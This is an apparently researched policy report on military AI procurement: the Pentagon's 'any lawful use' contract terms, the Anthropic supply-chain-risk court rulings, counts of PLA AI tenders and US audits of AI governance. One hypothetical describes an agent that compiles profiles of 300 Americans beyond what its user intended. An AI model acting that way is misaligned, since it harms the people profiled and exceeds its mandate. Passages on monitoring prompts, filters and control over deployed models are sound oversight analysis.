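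The comparison covers only the building of a prototype. Software that thousands of people use also needs security fixes, user support and repairs at any hour. Soldiers change posts every few years, so the person who understands a program may soon leave. Green's project partly addresses this problem. His agents kept documentation in plain English, and a colleague who had not helped build the software took it over. That handover is encouraging, but it happened soon after the work was finished and does not show that a unit could maintain hundreds of such programs for ten years.

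Buying can also go well. Salesforce, the supplier, says it finished a call centre for the Army's personnel command four months early and more than $1 million under budget. Many organisations need much the same payroll or email software, so a commercial product spreads the cost of maintenance over all its customers. The case for building is stronger for small tools that fit one unit's work and for the connections between an agent and military databases, which would often otherwise tie the unit to a supplier.

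Even a unit that buys everything else should consider writing its own tests. The brigade in the spare-parts example could keep 500 old fault notes and the orders an experienced clerk would have placed for them. When the supplier replaced the model, the supply chief could run all 500 notes through the new one before letting any cheap orders go out without approval. At ten cents a run, the test would cost $50 in tokens, and the brigade could use the same notes to compare the agent with a competitor's.

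## What contract terms and court records show about who sets the limits

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The phrase lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's usage policy forbids. Hegseth also told the department to use models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) thinks this instruction can reasonably be read to cover technical limits too, such as a model's training to refuse certain requests.

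Anthropic, the first company to supply a frontier model on the government's classified networks, refused to accept the phrase for two uses of its Claude models. The lawsuits that followed made public emails, memoranda and technical evidence that officials and contractors normally keep private.

### What the phrase changes

The contract term "any lawful use" limits what a supplier may forbid, but it doesn't define which uses are lawful. Tillipman points out that the government is often the only one interpreting the law when it acts, and that a court may consider the question months later or never. The law can also permit more than policy does. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, for example, is a policy that a defence secretary could relax without going to Congress.

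The effect of the phrase varies with the type of contract:

| Contract | What the phrase does | What a supplier can do about a use it objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negotiated contract | Settles in the government's favour a point the two sides would otherwise bargain over | Usually keep working and claim money afterwards |
| Commercial purchase | Overrides the company's standard acceptable use policy | Usually keep working and claim money afterwards |
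| Other transaction agreement | Adds a fixed term to a contract with almost no defaults | Only what the two sides wrote into the agreement |
| Enterprise agreement | Covers every unit that orders under it | Depends on the rules behind the main agreement |
| Model inside another contractor's product | Binds the main contractor, which needs matching rights from the developer | Depends on the developer's separate deal with that contractor |

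The last row mattered for Anthropic because many military users got Claude through other companies' products, including Palantir's Maven Smart System. A new agreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon might not have settled what those users could do with Claude.

### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" in a deal it announced on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth broke with Anthropic. The part of the contract it published addresses contentious uses by citing existing law and policy on autonomous weapons, surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in policing. According to OpenAI, the contract refers to these rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy should not loosen the contract's limits. Tillipman could not check this without the full text, and OpenAI had not disclosed the contract type.

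Three days later, after protests from users and from employees of OpenAI and Google, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted amendments on social media. The new wording bans using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as leaving the interpretation to the Pentagon. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using its services.

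Anthropic wanted outright bans that did not depend on the government's reading of the law. OpenAI's ban contains the word "intentionally", so it may not cover accidental surveillance. In a hypothetical case, an analyst asks an agent to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts, and the agent combines commercial databases into profiles of 300 Americans who once dealt with his companies. The Pentagon could argue that this surveillance was not intentional, because the analyst did not set out to watch Americans. Anthropic's wording might not cover the case either, because 300 people may not amount to "mass" surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, as the agent does in this example.

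### How the talks with Anthropic broke down

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance while those limits were in force.

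In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company dropped most of them but kept the two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, traded draft terms by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

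An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the question to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) on the news site Bot Mutiny. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

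Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Only after that announcement, on 2 March, did Michael finish a four-page risk memorandum justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning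 of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument concerns software that an operation already depends on. Michael told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call. Refusals also caused trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude turned down some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

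Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of software the military cannot do without. One could also argue, in support of his objection, that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon that is listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

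Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows how its model fails and should not have to sell it for work it considers unsafe. The company asked the Pentagon only to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, not to give them up. Hegseth himself told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from. On this view, the Pentagon could fairly end the contract but could not fairly stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

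These positions are compatible before a sale, when either side can refuse the deal, but they conflict once a model is in use, because the military needs time to replace it. A contract could require the supplier to keep the existing model running for a fixed period after a disagreement. Amodei's offer to help with a transition suggests that the company might have accepted such a term.

The two limits also rest on partly different grounds. Whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon is a technical question, and better test results could change the answer. A software company has less claim to special knowledge about whether the government should be able to compile data on millions of Americans, which is mostly a political question. An early analysis in Lawfare accepted that the Pentagon had real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier, but argued that the designation exceeded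 what the law allows.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin reviewed the designation under the first law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed only the exclusion under the second law.

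| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Reason for the Pentagon's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
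| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Could come afterwards |

Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not followed the required procedure. He had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the record contained only a standard phrase to that effect. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

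The technical evidence went against the Pentagon too. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the government did not rebut it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

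On the free speech claim, Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The company's limits had been in place for two years without a recorded supply chain concern. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. She ruled against Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

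The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law more broadly. It covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its operation, among other things. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, the judges took "manipulate" to mean arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither word, on their reading, requires a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", Katsas wrote. (CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.)

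Anthropic told the judges that it had no remote switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. Their argument has some force, since Hegseth wants new commercial models within 30 days of release. Katsas also described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But every large language model is unpredictable, not only Anthropic's, and Rao's description of the technology at the hearing in May as "a fundamental black box", which Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports, applies to them all.

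The majority treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless, because the Pentagon later sent Anthropic its reasons, considered the company's reply and rejected it on 3 June. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the company was excluded because it refused to accept a contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, arguing that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress meant manipulation through subversive, deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the law's history points to different threats. Henderson's reading explains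 why Congress included those words, but the majority's better explains the change from "an adversary" to "any person".

The broad reading could cover OpenAI as well. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud and says it can monitor use and update its filters, so it may have more power to block a military request than Anthropic did. If "deny" means declining to allow something, those filters could make OpenAI a supply chain risk whenever a secretary decided they were too strict.

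The two statutory rulings are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts' findings on motive are harder to reconcile, because both courts judged decisions Hegseth made in the same few days. Lin had more evidence of hostility to consider, since the social media orders were part of her case.

### The rehearing request and the replacement suppliers

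On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required and punished the company for its speech.

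The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The court appears not to have decided by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

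The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models before the litigation ended. In September Michael said that it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off them and expected to finish that month, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). A win on appeal might therefore help the next supplier that wants to refuse a use more than it helps Anthropic's military sales.

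In May 2026, between the D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the designation and its final ruling, the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies for AI on its classified networks. Having several suppliers makes a unit less likely to lose an important tool because one company objects to a use, but it also gives each company less power to bargain for limits. Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to let the government do whatever it wanted.

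The number of agreements does not show whether all eight companies accepted the same terms. Comparing their limits would require reading the contracts and any separate deals with the contractors that build the models into other products.

### Can contracts do the work of legislation?

Tillipman argues that the United States has begun to regulate military AI by contract and that contracts are badly suited to the job. They bind only the parties that sign them, and officials negotiate them without the public debate that legislation normally gets. OpenAI's surveillance clause is good evidence for her view, because the company changed it within three days of a public backlash and another supplier may agree to different terms. The Americans whose data an agent might collect have no part in these negotiations.

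Tillipman accepts that the Constitution's limits on searches and the surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a supplier signs. Her concern is that officials and companies are working out in private how old laws apply to new capabilities. Thayer's argument can support hers, since neither wants a company's usage policy to govern the military. They disagree about how far the government's own view of what is lawful is enough until Congress acts.

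Contracts do handle technical detail better than legislation. When the Army requested cyber-defence agents, for example, it asked for a switch that stops pending actions within seconds. Congress would struggle to write a requirement like that for every system, or to update it as the technology changed. Contracts are also a sensible place for rules on logs, notice of model changes and the return of data.

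A statute might not have prevented the Anthropic dispute either. Congress had already passed two laws on supply chain risk, and the judges disagreed about whether similar wording in those laws covered a supplier that openly enforced its terms. Neither court decided whether the two disputed uses are lawful. A useful surveillance statute would have to settle points that OpenAI's clause leaves open, such as whether profiles built from purchased data count as surveillance and whether unintended collection breaks the rule.

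Tillipman is therefore right about surveillance and lethal force, which affect people outside the contract. Her case is weaker for office agents, whose mistakes mostly affect the department that bought them. She wrote in March, before either court's final ruling, and the rulings strengthen one of her points. Anthropic needed months of litigation and won only part of what it sought, so a smaller supplier that objects to a use has poor prospects.

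### Enforcing a clause on a secret network

Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in its contracts. Once its staff deliver a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, they cannot see the prompts, so they would not normally know if an analyst used Claude for mass surveillance. Like the $500 limit in the spare-parts agent's instructions, the ban on mass surveillance works only as long as people choose to follow it.

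If Anthropic learned of a breach from a leak or a whistleblower, it could complain, seek whatever remedy the contract provides or refuse to supply the next model. None of these steps would undo the surveillance. Anthropic also might not be able to cut off the current model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

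OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier more practical control. The company says it can operate its own filters and have cleared staff check for violations because its models run only in the cloud. A filter can block a request before any harm occurs, but it can also block a lawful request by mistake, which the Pentagon fears.

Trump narrowed this kind of supplier control in June 2026. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum requires suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. If the rule also covers filters, OpenAI might need approval to tighten them after discovering misuse.

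The Pentagon could make a usage limit enforceable without giving the supplier a veto. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, already records a risk score for each prompt, although Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. A contract could require the Pentagon to keep those records and let a cleared inspector from outside the unit compare them with the agreed limits. The inspector would usually find a violation only after it had happened. For irreversible uses, such as launching a weapon, the Pentagon would also have to restrict what the agent's account can do before anyone switches the agent on.

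## What large sets of tenders show, in China and elsewhere

Few purchases end in court, so court records like those in the Anthropic case cover only a handful of suppliers. Researchers collect and count thousands of a military's public notices to study what it buys as a whole. The method is especially useful for China, which publishes far fewer orders, audits and contracts than the United States.

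A tender is a request to suppliers that describes what a unit wants. An award notice names the winner and often gives the price. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), launched a procurement website in 2005. *PLA Procurement Website* (Lewis, 2005) cites a Chinese police officer who expected the site to reduce corruption.

### How researchers pick out the AI purchases

The main count of awards comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) searched award notices from January 2023 to December 2024 for hundreds of Chinese terms related to AI. They then checked each result's title for AI and non-AI keywords, and used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the notice with a written definition. If the two checks disagreed, a person decided.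 This left 2,857 awards, from which the model extracted the winner, the bidders and the price.

In January 2024, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won one of these awards, worth about $167,000, to develop a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System". "Intelligent decision control" is on both of the study's lists of AI terms, so the notice entered the data without further review if the model also classified it as AI-related. The researchers classed the university as a research institution and counted this contract among its 33. An outsider can learn the supplier, the price and the rough purpose of the work from this, but not what the system controls, whether a person approves its decisions or whether it ever worked.

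The broad definition includes anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that could run them, and data collection, but not medical systems. The title keywords counted as signs of AI include "data", "software" and "server", so an ordinary database could pass the keyword test. If the model also classified it as AI, only the researchers' spot checks would catch the error.

Totals vary widely with the definition used. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese organisations, used two keywords, "smart" and "intelligence", and found 1,617 tenders since 2020 among more than 850,000 records. CSET's separate study of requests found over 9,000 in two years.

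Even the total number of notices is uncertain. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that the PLA's platform posts around 25,000 a day. At that rate, Datenna's 850,000 records would cover only 34 days. The two organisations may be counting different things, but until someone explains the gap, nobody can use these figures to work out what share of PLA purchases involve AI.

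### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI-related contract. They classified the 338 that had won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 243 (72%) | 764 (48%) | $100.8 million (26%) | $170,000 |
| State-owned firms | 40 (12%) | About 410 (26%) | $242.9 million (63%) | $747,000 |
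| Universities and research institutes | 55 (16%) | 423 (26%) | $43.4 million (11%) | $161,000 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the state firms' average contract value and the share of their notices that list no price. "Private" means only that a firm does not report state ownership, and some of these firms probably have hidden or informal ties to the state.

Private firms are the largest group of suppliers, but state firms get most of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. The most successful private firm, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for speech translation and one for a decision-support system. Civilian universities also do military work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won contracts for a maritime "kill web" and for making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies, according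 to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

All three groups won between 61 and 63 percent of the contracts they bid for. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition, though they acknowledge that each notice lists only the three best bids. The comparison also includes only organisations that won at least twice. A private firm that bid 20 times and won once would be left out, so the similar rates are weak evidence of fair competition.

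The increase over time is also hard to interpret, because the PLA may have bought more AI or published more of its purchases. The number of awards between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, or about 20 percent (the study gives 16). CSET's older dataset, *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, is no better as a baseline, because researchers selected its 343 award notices from April to November 2020 for a narrower study of AI equipment. *Harnessed Lightning*, the 2021 report based on those notices, had already found that most suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

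### What the PLA asks for

Requests describe what a unit wants in more detail than awards do. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model and read a large part of them. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and mostly left out drones and robots. They found no requests for major weapons.

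Decision support is one of the main themes in the tenders. Some units wanted software that reads news, social media and business data to predict unrest or political tension. Others wanted help planning operations or choosing targets. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially interested in such tools because its leaders distrust the judgement of their own officers. If so, the officers supervising the software would be the ones whose judgement it is meant to compensate for.

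Most targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and many concerned ships and submarines. One unit wanted to combine sonar data with data from other sensors to identify small objects underwater. For swarms, units asked for communications that let drones act as a group, and for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

The PLA also wanted AI for propaganda and for security at home. One request was for a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages that staff could use to make deepfakes. Another combined over 1,000 cameras with more than 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Several units wanted to check phones for gambling apps or visits to foreign websites, possibly to monitor their own soldiers.

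Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues reasonably take as a sign of experiments and prototypes. Many also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excluded the newest companies.

The study does not count requests by task, because many are vague or cover several tasks. For example, in August 2025 a PLA unit wanted one system for translation, answering questions, writing documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. A researcher could count this as an office tool, an intelligence tool or both. The study is therefore good evidence of the range of tasks the PLA wants AI to do, but not of how much it wants each one.

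### Tenders that name DeepSeek

McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes that August 2025 request, which called for a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. Another PLA document called for DeepSeek in a command system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. A third, from a unit in Anhui province in March 2025, called for it in a cyber range, where staff practise attacking and defending networks.

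The Jamestown Foundation also counted dozens of notices from a six-month period in 2025 that asked for DeepSeek-based tools, and found that private companies had won most of the contracts. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in Jamestown's set.

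In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the investigation's procurement records include an October 2024 notice for models from the Chinese developer Zhipu to run on a military office network. In January 2026 the military also sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen.

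The most direct reference to AI agents is second-hand, in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a short news summary of the House investigation. It mentions that the military has explored using several Chinese models for agents and software development on isolated networks, but does not describe what the agents would do.

The committees also cite a 10 July notice for a cyber range. It uses the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which McFaul and Bresnick also quote from the March 2025 notice. The two notices could be for separate purchases or for two stages of one. CSET's 9,000 requests could likewise include some purchases twice, because they cover both early announcements of an intention to buy and the tenders themselves.

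The PLA can download DeepSeek's models and run them on its own servers, so DeepSeek has much less power to impose limits on the PLA than Anthropic or OpenAI has to impose limits on the Pentagon. But the PLA still needs computers. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules bar from export to China, to do research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The request does not show whether the laboratory got the chips.

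Some Chinese military researchers, in papers cited by the Jamestown Foundation, warn that the models may give unstable advice, including over-aggressive choices of targets, and that automated reasoning may weaken human oversight. Supporters of wider use also want safeguards. These papers are evidence of a debate among specialists, but they don't show what safeguards a unit must have before it uses a model.

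### Comparing China with the United States and Europe

The CSET studies cover only China, and the American and British figures described earlier are not counts of AI contracts. Britain's 300 purchases through its new commercial pathways, for example, include more than AI.

Counting American contracts in the same way could also mislead. When the Army replaced 75 contracts with its Palantir agreement, the count would have fallen from 75 to one even if units then bought more software. Adding up contract values would be no better, because American announcements often give a maximum value, while Chinese award notices usually give a price.

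The prices in the Chinese award notices total $535.5 million over two years, though about a quarter of the notices give no price. Per year, that is less than 0.1 percent of a $300 billion defence budget, and China's is probably larger. The US Air Force's single order under the Salesforce contract was worth $72 million, or 13 percent of the Chinese total, although it was mostly for ordinary software licences. The Chinese notices evidently cover many small jobs and omit most of the large ones.

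With that caution, the types of purchase do look different:

| Country | What the public evidence mostly shows |
|---|---|
| China | Small custom projects for sensing, targeting, decision support, surveillance and propaganda; Chinese models on the military's own servers |
| United States | Large agreements for commercial models, data platforms and office software; some specialised agents, such as those for cyber defence |
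| Britain | Decision-support and command software; a system for swapping models |
| France | A framework agreement for Mistral's models; agents that the defence ministry's own engineers develop |

All four countries want software that helps commanders make decisions. Some of the differences between them probably come from what each government publishes. The Pentagon announces large agreements but not most of the tasks its units carry out under them, while the PLA publishes small tasks but hides many of its large programmes. This table lists no American deepfake tenders, for instance, but the Pentagon may still have such tools.

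### Which findings hold up

The safest conclusion is that PLA units have tried to buy AI for a wide range of military tasks, including decision support, targeting and drone control. The published requests support this conclusion even if other purchases are secret. A loose definition of AI also matters little when a unit names a particular language model, and CSET, the Jamestown Foundation and Reuters each found requests for DeepSeek.

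It is also fairly safe to conclude that state firms still receive most of the money. The studies leave out classified contracts, and including them would probably raise state firms' share, because these firms have traditionally supplied China's major weapons. The finding that private firms make up 72 percent of suppliers is less certain because it covers only repeat winners of public contracts.

It is much less certain whether the PLA uses the software. In November 2024 it requested robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied them. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract can get follow-on work through non-public contracts. A prototype that never worked and one that the PLA ordered in large numbers could therefore leave the same public record.

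Other researchers can also check less of the evidence than they once could. CSET released the raw data for its 2021 study, but Probasco and colleagues cite no individual requests, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. If the PLA now publishes less, a future count could fall even as its purchases rise. Readers also have to trust the choice of examples. McFaul and Bresnick selected theirs to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, and the committees' Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. Documents written to make a case are more likely to include unusual requests than routine ones, though this does not make the notices less genuine.

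Outsiders could learn more about human supervision from the notices than the studies have reported. McFaul and colleagues included the Chinese for "human in the loop" among their search terms, but they do not report how many awards contained it. Researchers who still have the documents could count the requests that use the phrase, then check whether the person in the loop has to approve each action or only watch.

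## What auditors, legislators and information requests found

Tender notices show what a unit asked for, but auditors can often find out what happened next because they can question officials and read internal records. At the Pentagon, this work falls mainly to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the department's own inspector general. Both can recommend changes but cannot force officials to make them. A recommendation stays open until the auditors are satisfied that officials have acted. The British evidence comes mainly from a parliamentary committee and a freedom of information request.

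### Guidance on buying AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the Pentagon's documents with what 13 private companies told auditors about how they buy AI. It found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and no timetable for writing any. The Army, Navy and Air Force had no guidance of their own, though military officials said it would help. Some offices had written informal advice, for example on negotiating data rights.

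The Pentagon agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations. By May 2025 its AI office had published a broader strategy and drafted a decision aid, and GAO rated the main recommendation as partially addressed. The other three, one for each military department, were still open because the departments were waiting for the AI office to finish its overdue document before completing their own.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. Four of the purchases were military: the Air Force chatbot NIPRGPT, the Army's Cyclops targeting software, the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared AI infrastructure, and the part of Maven in which an intelligence agency uses AI to find possible targets in images. Officials at every agency said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

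The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Maven's officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries, and they began adding performance measures to later contracts. Hegseth's reforms also put speed first, so buyers could again save time by writing vague contracts that give them little to enforce.

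Prices were another problem. Army officials working on Cyclops, which is meant for the XM-30 combat vehicle, received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The Army refused to pay the total of more than $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of about 1,700 vehicles. Linchpin officials said that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the infrastructure it needs afterwards.

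None of the four agencies required staff to record lessons like these, so a unit negotiating for similar software might never hear about the price the Army rejected. GAO recommended that the Pentagon collect such lessons, including useful contract clauses, and share them with other agencies. The Pentagon agreed, but its 2022 plan for responsible AI had already called for a toolkit with standard contract language, and that toolkit was reportedly still under development in September 2025.

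GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they don't show how common each problem is. The audit took 18 months, and the newest of the 44 contracts GAO analysed dates from February 2025, before the Pentagon's first agreements with OpenAI and the other frontier developers. The audit is therefore much better evidence about early AI contracts than about agents.

### The list of AI systems

Most federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt. When GAO studied generative AI at 12 agencies in 2025, it could review inventories from only 11. For its review of AI purchases, GAO found civilian examples in public inventories and worked with Pentagon officials to find military ones in a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

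The Pentagon had 378 reported AI "use cases" by February 2026, according to officials quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). A use case is a specific situation in which the department uses AI. The count does not show how many people use each system or which systems can act without approval. A chatbot with a million users and a trial on one ship could each count as one case.

Publishing the whole list could help an enemy, especially the entries on target recognition, but the risk is much lower for software that sorts invoices. The Pentagon could publish the unclassified office uses and state, for each one, whether a person approves the system's actions, watches them or reviews them afterwards.

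### The people responsible for "Responsible AI"

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Its AI office writes the guidance, and the military services and agencies carry out most of it. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks, and a working council was supposed to help the department's components coordinate.

AI office officials admitted to GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes their explanation that they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble finding out about other organisations' practices while setting up its own governance system. The council still has no charter.

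Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the AI office had also filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. GAO recommended that the office define the council's roles and how often it meets, and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both.

Missed meetings and unfilled posts do not show that any AI system failed. GAO included agentic AI among the uses it examined, making this one of the few audits so far to touch on agents. Its two recommendations, however, concern the staff who guide the work, not how any agent behaved.

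The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed. GAO notes that under the January 2026 strategy the term includes using models free of supplier limits on lawful military uses. The division in charge is expected both to have AI systems rigorously assessed and to streamline the rules that slow their adoption, and these two jobs can conflict. Britain's Defence AI Centre has much the same conflict.

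### Missing agreements and faulty access forms

In 2024 the Department of Defense Inspector General set out to examine how the department's AI office governed and bought AI, but found the governance so incomplete that it left the buying for a possible later review. Its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s …* (2024) reports that the directive defining the office's responsibilities was due in June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. Officials said this had caused confusion about what those responsibilities were. They blamed the delay on the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff to publish policy.

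The Department of War Inspector General's later *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) tested the office's work more directly by examining Advana, the data platform that Hegseth split up in January 2026. Advana collected data from 437 other systems. The auditors left out the 50 financial systems, which other auditors check, and found no data-sharing agreement on file for 78 of the remaining 387. One system had been connected since November 2021 but did not have an agreement until October 2024, during the audit.

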